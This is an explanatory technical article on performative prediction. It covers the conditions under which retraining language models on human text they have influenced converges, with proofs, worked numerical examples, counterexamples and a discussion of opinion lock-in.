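# Convergence conditions for retraining language models on human data they influenced

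## The cycle of deployment, human influence and retraining

Performative prediction occurs when deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. For example, when a navigation app predicts that a side road will be quick, drivers take that road and it fills up. Large language models are also performative in this sense. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then releases it. People read its answers, write with its help and sometimes change their minds, and what they write afterwards goes into the training data of the next model.

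After many rounds of retraining, the models may converge, so that training on fresh data returns the model already in use. They may also swing back and forth, or move further in one direction each round. If they converge, the result may be quite different from what people thought before the first model was deployed. The outcome depends largely on how strongly people respond to the model and how tightly the new data determine the next one. The theory of performative prediction defines both precisely.

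### One turn of the cycle

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed on the European Union market on 3 September 2026, is a current example of the cycle. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training data include web pages from crawls that ran from about March 2013 to May 2026. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so many people who wrote for the web in the last three and a half years of that period could use a language model. The data also include material that OpenAI generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports using no user conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself, but it does use data from services such as ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, which ran on earlier models.

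Anthropic (2026) gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026 for Claude Opus 5. Such dates only loosely indicate when the text was written, because a crawler that visits a page in 2026 may find text from 2010. OpenAI's summary does not give the amount of data from each source, so a reader cannot work out from it how much of the text an earlier model influenced.

People's reactions to a model's responses are another source of training data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may still train on the whole conversation.

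One cycle can take months or only a few hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fast version that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, runs for its coding model Composer. Cursor serves a version of the model to users, collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from their sessions, and converts the users' responses into reward scores. It adjusts the model's weights toward higher reward, tests the result for regressions and deploys it. The whole process takes about five hours. To compare old and new versions, Cursor tracked measures including how often the model's edits stayed in the user's code and how often the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

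### Three kinds of data

Deployment sends back text that people wrote under the model's influence, text that the model wrote, and people's judgements of the model's outputs.

In influenced human text, a person may type every word but get the ideas or vocabulary from a model. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 people while they watched replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. The writers had shifted from searching their memories for ideas to judging and elaborating the assistant's ideas. The influence may also extend to speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a rise in AI-associated words in unscripted spoken English, with AI influence as a plausible cause. Developers will find such data hard to recognise because any test of authorship would classify it as human.

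Developers deliberately produce some of the model-written text used in training, as OpenAI did with its GPT-5 models, and the rest comes from the web, where people publish what chatbots drafted. Training indiscriminately on such text over successive model generations can remove rare content, a problem researchers call model collapse. This can happen without any change in people's opinions. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes model collapse, which occurs in a closed technical loop, from the social loop, which passes through the people and institutions that select what persists. The social loop can have consequences even if nobody retrains a model.

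Judgements include ratings, choices between two answers, and a programmer's deletion of a suggested edit. They need not contain any new text. The developer uses them to decide which of the model's existing outputs to make more likely, and the model may have shaped the preferences behind them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In this loop, users pick one of several outputs, the developer trains the next model on the picks, and the users' preferences drift toward whatever the new model tends to produce.

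The three mix in practice. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes a process in which models draft public text, people choose what to publish, automated filters remove some of it, and some of the rest is used to train later models. An article produced this way has a model's wording but was selected by a person, and reading it may have changed its editor's mind. Sorting the data is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, a filter that removes machine-written text won't catch a view that a person picked up from a chatbot, sincerely holds, and writes down in her own words.

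### Earlier work on forecasts that change their outcomes

Economists and sociologists described the problem long before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, begin with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told the parable of a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour of insolvency. He contrasted it with Halley's comet, whose orbit is not affected by predictions. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

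Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954. They showed that a published forecast can come true despite its own influence, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. On a square plot of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point, the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

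Suppose voters rally to the underdog, so that a candidate receives 70 percent of the vote minus two fifths of the share the pollster predicts for her. A forecast of 60 percent then yields 46 percent, while a forecast of 50 percent yields exactly 50. The second forecast is a resting point, because a pollster who publishes it has no reason to revise it. The proof shows that such a point exists. As Perdomo (2025) observes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani left open how to find it efficiently.

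Machine learning researchers took up the question in 2020, with the first version of *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021). The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Saying "I apologize" performs an act, while an ordinary statement describes one. Economists in the 1950s had considered one central forecast about a whole economy. A deployed model instead makes a separate prediction for each person or case, and it may be too simple to fit its data perfectly under any circumstances. Developers already retrained their models whenever the data drifted, and Perdomo and colleagues asked when this retraining settles at a stable point.

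### The cycle in symbols

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that people produce after the developer deploys a model with parameters θ. In the navigation app example, one setting of θ might send a tenth of the drivers down the side road, where trips then take about ten minutes. Another might send half of them, and trips there then take twenty-five minutes. D maps each setting to the distribution of travel times that results. The developer generally does not know D and learns about it by deploying models and observing the resulting data.

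In its basic form, the map has no memory, so the same model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. The map also leaves out changes in the data that the model didn't cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the ageing of a hospital's patients as an example. For a language model, a war or an election would be another.

The training loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model θ predicts a piece of data z. Language models commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. If 100 answers to a question include 60 "yes" and 40 "no", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.778 at 0.8.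 The average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the share in the data. More generally, Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, states that retraining copies the distribution of the data, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

Repeated risk minimization is full retraining on the data produced under the last deployed model, followed by deployment of the result, again and again:

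θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ)

The old model, θₜ, appears only in the data, and the candidate, θ, only in the loss. Each round therefore treats the data as given, even though the new model will change them again. The pollster in the underdog election would do the same if she published each election's result as her forecast for the next. Starting at 60 percent, her forecasts would be 60, 46, 51.6 and 49.4, approaching 50 even though she never works out how voters react to them.

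A model is performatively stable when it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining by repeated risk minimization converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape. Cursor's five-hour rounds are closer to a variant their paper treats separately, in which each round takes one small step from the existing parameters instead of fitting the new data completely.

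To make "weakly enough" precise, the theory measures how far apart two distributions are using the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth spread along a line, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. If 100 people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 and 20 of them each go up by one point, the distribution has moved by 0.2. If the same 20 go up by five points instead, it has moved by 1.0. When the only answers are "no" and "yes", coded as 0 and 1, a rise in "yes" from 60 to 65 percent is a distance of 0.05. Sensitivity, written ε, is the most the data distribution can move, by this measure, per unit change in the model. Applying this to written language requires choosing how to measure the distance between two texts, and ε depends on that choice.

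### One question followed through several models

We can work through the cycle numerically using an invented example with one yes-or-no question, whether cities should close their centres to cars. Let p be the share of answers that say yes, and let the stance be the log-odds of yes, ln(p/(1 − p)). A stance of 0 is an even split, 0.4 is about 60 percent yes, and −0.4 is about 40 percent yes. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding influences together never pushes a share outside the range 0 to 100 percent.

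Assume that when the deployed model has stance m, people produce text with stance s + b × m. The independent signal, s, is the part of their output that does not depend on the deployed model. The feedback strength, b, is how far their stance moves per unit of the model's stance, and it is negative when people react against the model. Since retraining copies what people produce, the next model's stance is

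mₜ₊₁ = s + b × mₜ

Hardt derives this rule from the cross-entropy loss. The slope of the average loss with respect to the candidate model's log-odds equals the share of yes the candidate predicts minus the share in the data. The slope is zero only when the two shares are equal, which happens when the candidate's stance equals s + b × mₜ. The rule is a straight line in log-odds even though people's percentages follow a curve. With s = 0.4 and b = 0.5, people end up at 33 percent yes if the model is at 10 percent, 60 percent if it is at 50, and 82 percent if it is at 90.

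Suppose that the first model learns from text that predates any deployment, and so starts at 0.4.

| Model | Stance | Share of "yes" | Distance from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 65% | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.7 | 67% | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 68% | 0.05 |
| Resting point | 0.8 | 69% | 0 |

The stance stops changing when the next stance equals the last, so m = s + b × m, which gives m = s/(1 − b). With s = 0.4 and b = 0.5, this resting point is 0.8, and the remaining distance to it halves in every round because b is one half. These values of s and b are assumed, and nobody has measured them for any real question.

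In the example, the first model reproduces public opinion exactly, but opinion still moves because people add half of the model's stance to their own. The equation would be the same if people instead started with a view of 0.8 and moved halfway toward the model's. They would then produce half of 0.8 plus half of m, which is 0.4 + 0.5 × m. The resting point would also be the same, but 0.8 would be what people thought to begin with, so the loop would have distorted nothing. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what people would write without a model, which the example takes to be 0.4.

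The example covers one topic, but real models take positions on many. Hardt's general version lets s and b differ between inputs and lets the model's stance on one topic affect what people write about another. The example also leaves out sampling error, although a developer who saw only 1,000 answers with a true share of 60 percent would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. It assumes that everyone responds to the model in the same way. If half of people ignored the model (b = 0) and half followed it closely (b = 1), the average b would still be 0.5, but under a model at 0.8 the two halves would be at 60 and 77 percent, and the overall share would be 68.4 percent instead of 69.0. The example also assumes that people respond immediately and fully, and that the training data contain only what they write, with no model-written text or ratings.

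## The conditions under which retraining converges

In the underdog election, each new forecast was two fifths as far from 50 percent as the previous one. The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives exact conditions under which retraining shrinks distances this way.

Let G(θ) be the model that a developer gets by retraining fully on the data produced under θ. Repeated risk minimization is then θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ). Suppose that the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, and that the distribution map is ε-sensitive. Then any two models θ and θ′ satisfy

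‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, here between two lists of parameters. If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below one. In that case there is exactly one performatively stable model, θ*, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × ‖θ₀ − θ*‖

The distance to the stable model shrinks geometrically, and (1 − εβ/γ)⁻¹ × ln(‖θ₀ − θ*‖/δ) rounds of retraining are enough to reduce it to δ.

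### What the three assumptions require

A distribution map is ε-sensitive if every pair of models satisfies

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

where W₁ is the earth mover's distance. For a language model, this means that a small update to the weights can only slightly change what people go on to write. Because the inequality must hold for every pair of models, ε reflects the worst case. If one small update makes a model reverse its advice on a question that many people ask, that pair alone could make ε large.

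The definition treats people as if they reacted to the parameters themselves, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that people usually see only the outputs. This makes the inequality harder to satisfy when two sets of weights are close together but give very different answers. Weights that are far apart but give identical answers don't cause a problem.

Smoothness concerns the gradient, ∇ℓ(z; θ), which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It can be thought of as the pull that a piece of data z exerts on the model during training. A loss is β-smooth if similar data exert similar pulls, and if the pull of any one piece of data changes gradually as the model changes:

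‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β × ‖z − z′‖

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β × ‖θ − θ′‖

The theorem on full retraining needs only the first inequality, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, restate it with smoothness in the data alone. For text, β depends on how the distance between texts is measured. "Cities should close their centres to cars" and "Cities should not close their centres to cars" differ by one word but pull the model in opposite directions, so a distance that counts changed words would make β large. A distance based on meaning would put the two sentences far apart and lower β, but it would also raise ε, because the data would then move further when people change their minds.

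Strong convexity sets a minimum on the curvature of the loss. A loss is γ-strongly convex if

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′) · (θ − θ′) + (γ/2) × ‖θ − θ′‖²

The first two terms on the right describe the tangent at θ′, so the loss must rise above every tangent at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ. If the loss curves steeply, the data clearly favor one model, but if it is nearly flat, many models fit almost equally well and a slight change in the data can change the best fit a lot. Neural networks, including language models, don't generally have a loss of this shape in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, by Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, starts from this fact, and the next section returns to it.

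For simple models, a developer can create the curvature by adding a penalty on large parameters. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) analyzes a logistic model with one parameter and a penalty of θ²/2. The second derivative of the loss is 1 plus a term between 0 and 1/4. The loss is therefore 1-strongly convex, and its gradient changes by at most 5/4 per unit of θ.

Changing the units of a model's parameters cannot make a loop meet the condition if it otherwise fails. If a developer rewrites a model so that every parameter is twice as large, ε halves, the smoothness in the data (β) also halves, and γ falls to a quarter, so εβ/γ is unchanged. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) makes this point in a footnote.

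### Why the distance shrinks

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′. Let f(φ) be the average loss of a candidate model φ on the data produced under θ, and f′(φ) its average loss on the data produced under θ′. Then G(θ) minimizes f, and G(θ′) minimizes f′.

The gradient of f is zero at G(θ), because G(θ) minimizes f. Strong convexity means that the size of the gradient is at least γ times the distance from G(θ), so at the other best fit, G(θ′), it is at least γ × ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.

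The gradient of f′ at G(θ′) is zero for the same reason, so any gradient f has there comes entirely from the difference between the two datasets. Moving a piece of data by one unit changes its pull by at most β, and turning one dataset into the other takes an average movement of W₁ per piece. The average pull can therefore differ by at most β × W₁. This step uses an equivalent definition of the earth mover's distance, which Zhao (2022) sets out in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*. Under that definition, W₁ is the largest possible gap between the two distributions' averages of a function whose value changes by at most one per unit of distance.

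Sensitivity supplies the last link, since W₁ is at most ε × ‖θ − θ′‖. Together, the steps give

γ × ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ β × W₁ ≤ βε × ‖θ − θ′‖

and dividing by γ gives the first part of the theorem. If the developer restricts the parameters to a limited region, a best fit may lie on its edge, where the gradient need not be zero. Perdomo and colleagues use an inequality that covers this case and reach the same bound.

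The second part follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. If each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most q, with q below one, then each change of model is at most q times the previous change. The changes add up to a finite total, so the models approach a limit, and retraining leaves that limit unchanged. There cannot be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Unlike the argument of Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani, this proof also shows that the stable model is unique and that retraining converges to it.

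### The running example with squared loss

The theorem is easiest to check with squared loss. Suppose the developer records each writer's stance y on car-free city centres as a number in log-odds and trains the model's stance m to minimize the average of (y − m)². The gradient is 2(m − y), which changes by 2 per unit of y or m, so β = 2. The curvature is also 2, so γ = 2.

Suppose also that a change in the model's stance moves every writer by b times that change. The whole distribution then shifts by |b| per unit of m, so ε = |b|. The contraction factor is |b| × 2/2 = |b|, and the theorem's threshold is exactly 1. Since the average minimizes squared loss, retraining gives s + b × m, the same rule as before. The bound is exact here because each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by exactly |b|. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use nearly the same setup as a test case. Their data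 follow a bell curve with mean 10 + εθ, and the stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε).

With s = 0.4 and a first model at 0.4, the number of retraining rounds depends heavily on b:

| Feedback strength b | Resting point | Share of "yes" at that stance | Rounds to come within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 57% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 69% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 4.00 | 98% | 56 |

A distance of 0.01 in log-odds is at most a quarter of a percentage point. When b is negative, the model alternates between the two sides of the resting point, for example going from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.275. The theorem's formula gives slightly higher counts, 8 rounds for b = 0.5 and 59 for b = 0.9, because its proof rounds a logarithm conservatively.

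Stronger feedback slows convergence in two ways. When b = 0.9, the resting point is nine times as far from the start as when b = 0.5, and each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap. Even from the same initial distance of 0.4, b = 0.9 would take 36 rounds. A developer that released two fully retrained models a year would need 28 years for 56 rounds.

A slowly converging loop is also easy to mistake for one that has already converged. In this example, when b is positive, the remaining distance to the limit equals the last change times b/(1 − b). If two successive models differ by 0.01, the remaining distance is 0.01 when b = 0.5 and 0.09 when b = 0.9.

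If the loop is a contraction, a developer cannot change where opinion eventually settles by choosing a slanted first model, although the slant will influence people in the meantime. For example, suppose two developers start with models at stances of −2 and 2, and each has its own population with the same s and b. With b = 0.5, their models would be 0.004 apart after ten rounds.

Hardt extends this to the case where s and b vary from round to round. If the size of b never exceeds some fixed number below one, the effect of the starting model still fades, but the models may never settle because there may be no single resting point. If s and b repeat in a cycle, the models end up repeating a cycle too. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that when a share α of the shift in the data has causes other than the model, the contraction factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. With α at one half, retraining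 could converge at twice the sensitivity. However, large outside shifts also move the stable model itself, so the retrained model may be some way from it each round.

### Where the guarantee is stricter than necessary

With cross-entropy loss, a loop can converge even though the theorem doesn't cover it. For yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the gradient is the model's predicted share of yes, p, minus the answer. It changes by 1 when the answer changes by 1, so β = 1. The curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.105 at a stance of 2 (88 percent yes). It approaches zero as the stance becomes extreme, so no single positive γ works for every stance.

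Restricting the range of stances restores a positive γ. With s = 0.4, b = 0.5 and stances between −2 and 2, γ is 0.105. The share of yes in people's answers changes by at most 0.125 per unit of m, so ε = 0.125 and εβ/γ = 1.19. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even though the stance follows s + b × m and its distance from the resting point halves every round. The theorem uses the lowest curvature and the highest sensitivity in the range, even if they occur at different stances. Narrowing the range to stances between 0 and 1 gives γ = 0.197, ε = 0.120 and εβ/γ = 0.61, which is below the threshold of 1.

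Adding a penalty of m²/2 to the loss raises γ to at least 1 at every stance and lowers the bound on the contraction factor to 0.125, which guarantees convergence. But the penalty also pulls the model toward an even split, so the model no longer faithfully copies what people write. When retraining converges, the model is at 52 percent yes while people write at 61 percent.

With several topics, even the exact size of the feedback can wrongly suggest that retraining won't converge. Suppose that each unit of change in the model's stance on car-free centres moves what people write about that topic by 0.5 and what they write about fuel taxes by 2. The model's stance on fuel taxes moves only what people write about fuel taxes, by 0.5 per unit. Two models that start one unit apart on car-free centres and agree on fuel taxes will differ by 0.5 and 2, respectively, after one round. The overall distance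 between them has roughly doubled, so the update is not a contraction in ordinary distance. But the gap on car-free centres halves every round, so its effect on fuel taxes shrinks too, and after ten rounds the two models differ by about 0.04 on fuel taxes.

Hardt's general rule for such linear loops is that retraining converges from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius of the feedback matrix is below one. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, and it determines growth over many rounds. In this example it is 0.5, but a single round can still stretch a distance by a factor of up to about 2.1. Early divergence between models therefore doesn't prove that retraining will fail to converge.

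### One gradient step per deployment

In repeated gradient descent, the variant closer to Cursor's practice, the developer takes one step downhill on the current data and deploys the result:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (the average of ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) over data from D(θₜ))

The step size, η, sets how far the parameters move. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to the unique stable model if η is at most 2/(β + γ) and

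ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ))

Each round then multiplies the distance between two models by at most

1 − η × (βγ/(β + γ) − ε(1.5ηβ² + β))

Both kinds of smoothness matter in this proof, because the gradient now depends on the old model as well as on the data. The condition is also stricter, since even with tiny steps ε must stay below γ/(β + γ), which is always less than γ/β.

In the running example with squared loss, the limit on |b| is 0.5 for very small steps and falls to 0.2 at the largest permitted step, η = 0.5. But a step of 0.5 moves the model exactly to the average of the data, which is the same as full retraining, and full retraining converges whenever |b| is below 1. The limit of 0.2 is therefore an artifact of the proof, at least in this case. Perdomo and colleagues left open whether the two methods differ in general.

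Later in 2020, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that gradient descent converges for every ε below γ/β if the step size is (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²) and the stable model does not lie on the edge of the permitted region. Smaller steps take more rounds. For b = 0.5, the formula gives a step of 0.1, and the distance to the stable model shrinks by a tenth per round, so coming within 0.01 of it takes 36 rounds instead of 6. For b = 0.9, the step is about 0.014, and the number of rounds rises from 56 to about 2,100.

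Frequent deployment could make up some of the difference. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, 36 rounds would take less than eight days. This estimate assumes that people have fully responded to each version before the developer collects data on it, which is unlikely for opinions. A later section discusses this problem.

### Learning from a finite sample

The results so far assume that the developer sees the entire distribution D(θ). With a finite sample, the data seem to move partly because people responded to the model and partly by chance. Perdomo and colleagues allow for this by requiring ε to be below γ/(2β), half the earlier limit. They also make the sample large enough that chance adds no more movement than the model does while the current model is further than δ from the stable one. Once the models come within δ, sampling error may stop them from getting closer, but with high probability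 they stay within δ.

The sample needed in round t grows in proportion to

(1/(εδ))ᵐ × log(t/p)

where m is the number of dimensions of each data point and p is the permitted probability of failure. The result also requires that extreme values be very rare. With b = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, 1/(εδ) is 25, so each additional dimension multiplies the requirement by 25. Leaving out the logarithm and an unknown constant, five dimensions need about 10 million samples, and ten need about 95 trillion. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions or more, so the theorem has no practical value for them.

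The required sample is so large because the proof needs it to match the true distribution in earth mover's distance, which takes enough data points to cover the whole space of possible data. Training doesn't need such a close match, because the gradient depends only on an average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use this to prove convergence even when the developer takes a gradient step and redeploys after every data point. They assume that ε is below γ/β and that the variability of the gradients is limited. After k deployments, the expected squared distance from the stable model is roughly proportional to 1/k.

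The speed of convergence depends on γ − εβ, the curvature that remains after subtracting the effect of feedback. In the running example, γ − εβ is 1 when b = 0.5 and 0.2 when b = 0.9. Since the main term in the bound contains the square of this quantity, the loop with b = 0.9 needs about 25 times as many deployments to reach the same accuracy, other things being equal.

They also analyse "lazy" deployment, in which the developer takes many gradient steps on fresh data before each release. This approximates full retraining and needs far fewer deployments than releasing an update after every data point. In their experiments, lazy deployment worked better than updating after every data point when feedback was strong, but worse when it was weak. A language model developer that trains on a large crawl between releases is much closer to lazy deployment.

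Deployments are often scarcer than data. Farina and Perdomo describe a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated risk minimization practical only when samples are easy to obtain, as they are in a simulation. Farina and Perdomo offer a method that doesn't need more deployments as εβ/γ approaches one, and that still finds a stable model when the ratio equals one. However, the number of deployments grows with the number of parameters, which is manageable for a small scoring model but infeasible for a language model with billions of weights.

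### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on a simulated bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, and about 45 percent of these were defaults. Each record had ten features, scaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Applicants could alter three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they held.

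Each simulated applicant sought a low predicted risk, subject to a penalty that rose with the square of any change to their features. The best response was to shift each of the three features by −ε times its weight in the bank's model. A weight of 0.01 would move a feature by one standard deviation at ε = 100 and by a ten-thousandth of one at ε = 0.01. These shifts did not affect whether an applicant defaulted. The code in WhyNot, the software package that includes the simulator, returns applicants to their original records before each response, so their responses did not depend on earlier models.

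The bank fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that made γ equal to 1,000 divided by the number of records, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the threshold γ/β was at most 0.027. The researchers tried ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Only the smallest value met the condition for full retraining, and none met the stricter condition for gradient descent. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Gradient descent followed the same pattern more slowly.

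The simulation used real financial records, but the researchers programmed the applicants' response with a rule that satisfies the sensitivity condition exactly. The simulation can therefore test how conservative the threshold is, but not whether real applicants or chatbot users respond that regularly. Kehrenberg and colleagues say they know of no study that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording how people responded to each.

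A smaller version of the experiment, with only two features, both of which applicants could alter, best shows how conservative the theorem is. Retraining still converged at ε = 25, far above any value the theorem covers, but at ε = 100 it oscillated without settling.

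## What happens when the conditions fail

Retraining can converge even when εβ/γ is above one, as it did in the two-feature credit simulation at ε = 25, but it isn't guaranteed to. A loop may have no stable model, or one that retraining moves away from. It may also have several, in which case the first model determines where retraining ends up.

### Counterexamples

The simplest failure that Perdomo and colleagues describe involves a threshold. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. Every outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and 1 if θ is below 1/2. A developer who deploys 1 sees only zeros, so she retrains to 0. She then sees only ones and retrains to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists, because no θ equals the outcome it causes. Two models on either side of 1/2 can be arbitrarily close and still produce data a distance of 1 apart,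 so no finite sensitivity ε exists. The argument of Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani doesn't apply either, since it requires the outcome to respond continuously.

Thresholds are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. Something similar could happen with a chatbot if campaigners mobilised only once its answers favoured the other side.

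Perdomo and colleagues also show that their theorem needs each of its assumptions. They give three more counterexamples, in which people respond smoothly but one of the other conditions fails.

In the first case, the loss is not strongly convex. A model θ between −1 and 1 has a loss of β × y × θ, and deploying it makes every outcome y = εθ. Take β = 1, ε = 0.01 and a first model at 0.1. Every outcome is then 0.001, so a candidate φ has a loss of 0.001 × φ, which is lowest at φ = −1. Once the developer deploys −1, every outcome is −0.01, the loss is −0.01 × φ, and the best candidate is 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1. The only stable model is 0, and retraining never reaches it from any other starting point. This happens however small ε is, because the loss is a straight line, and even a tiny slope puts its minimum at one end of the range. On fixed data, using a convex loss that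 isn't strongly convex would only slow training.

In the second counterexample, the loss is strongly convex but not smooth. It is C × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2) × (θ − 1)², and its gradient jumps where yθ = −1. Again, y = εθ. Suppose ε is 0.1, C is at least 30γ, and the first model is 2. Every outcome is then 0.2, and the first term of the loss is at its minimum for any candidate at or below −5. The second term grows with distance from 1, so the best fit is exactly −5. After that model is deployed, every outcome is −0.5, the first term is at its minimum for any candidate at or above 2, and the best fit is 2 again. Weaker feedback makes the swings wider. With ε = 0.01 and a large enough C, the models alternate between 2 and −50.

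In the third case, the loss is smooth and strongly convex, but ε is too large. This case uses squared loss and outcomes of 1 + εθ, which is the running example with s = 1 and b = ε. No stable model exists at ε = 1, the theorem's threshold.

### The running example at different feedback strengths

Each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the resting point s/(1 − b) by b. The loop's behaviour therefore depends on the sign of b and on whether its absolute value is above one. The table uses s = 0.4 and a first model at 0.4.

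| Feedback strength b | Resting point | Percentage of "yes" in six successive models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 (69%) | 60, 65, 67, 68, 68, 69 | Smooth approach |
| −0.5 | 0.27 (57%) | 60, 55, 57, 56, 57, 57 | Alternation that dies out |
| 1 | None | 60, 69, 77, 83, 88, 92 | Steady drift |
| 1.2 | −2.00 (12%) | 60, 71, 81, 90, 95, 98 | Runaway |
| −1 | 0.20 (55%) | 60, 50, 60, 50, 60, 50 | Constant alternation |
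| −1.2 | 0.18 (55%) | 60, 48, 62, 45, 65, 41 | Growing alternation |

At b = 1, each retraining adds 0.4 to the stance m, which never settles because m = 0.4 + m has no solution. At b = 1.2, people exaggerate the model's stance, and the share of "yes" answers rises from 60 to 98 percent in five retrainings. By the eighth, a sample of 1,000 answers would usually not contain a single "no".

The loop with b = 1.2 has a resting point at −2, but the distance from it grows by a fifth every round. Suppose two developers with separate but identical populations start their models on either side of that point, at −1.9 and −2.1. After 20 retrainings, the models would be at 1.8 and −5.8, or 86 percent and 0.3 percent "yes". With b = 0.5, the difference between the first models would have shrunk to almost nothing.

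A developer can keep the stance from growing forever by restricting the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a bounded, closed and convex region. But that model may be at the edge of the region. If the developer uses squared loss and only permits stances between −2 and 2, the loop with b = 1.2 stops at 2. People produce 2.8, and 2 is the closest the model can get. Further retraining changes nothing, even though the model answers "yes" 88 percent of the time and people do 94 percent of the time.

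### Lock-in when influence saturates

There is probably a limit to how far people exaggerate a model's stance. Suppose they produce 2·tanh(m) when the model has stance m. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so people's stance stays between −2 and 2. When m is near zero, people's stance is about double the model's. The curve flattens further out, and near m = 1.9, a small difference in the model's stance produces a difference about a sixth as large in people's.

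This loop has resting points near 1.9 and −1.9, or 87 and 13 percent "yes". Zero is also a resting point, but retraining moves nearby models away from it. If the first model is at 0.1, the shares of "yes" for successive models are 52, 55, 60, 68, 78, 85, 87 and 87 percent. If it is at −0.1, the shares are the mirror image and end at 13 percent. The gap between the two cases grows from five percentage points to 74, although the two populations respond to models in the same way.

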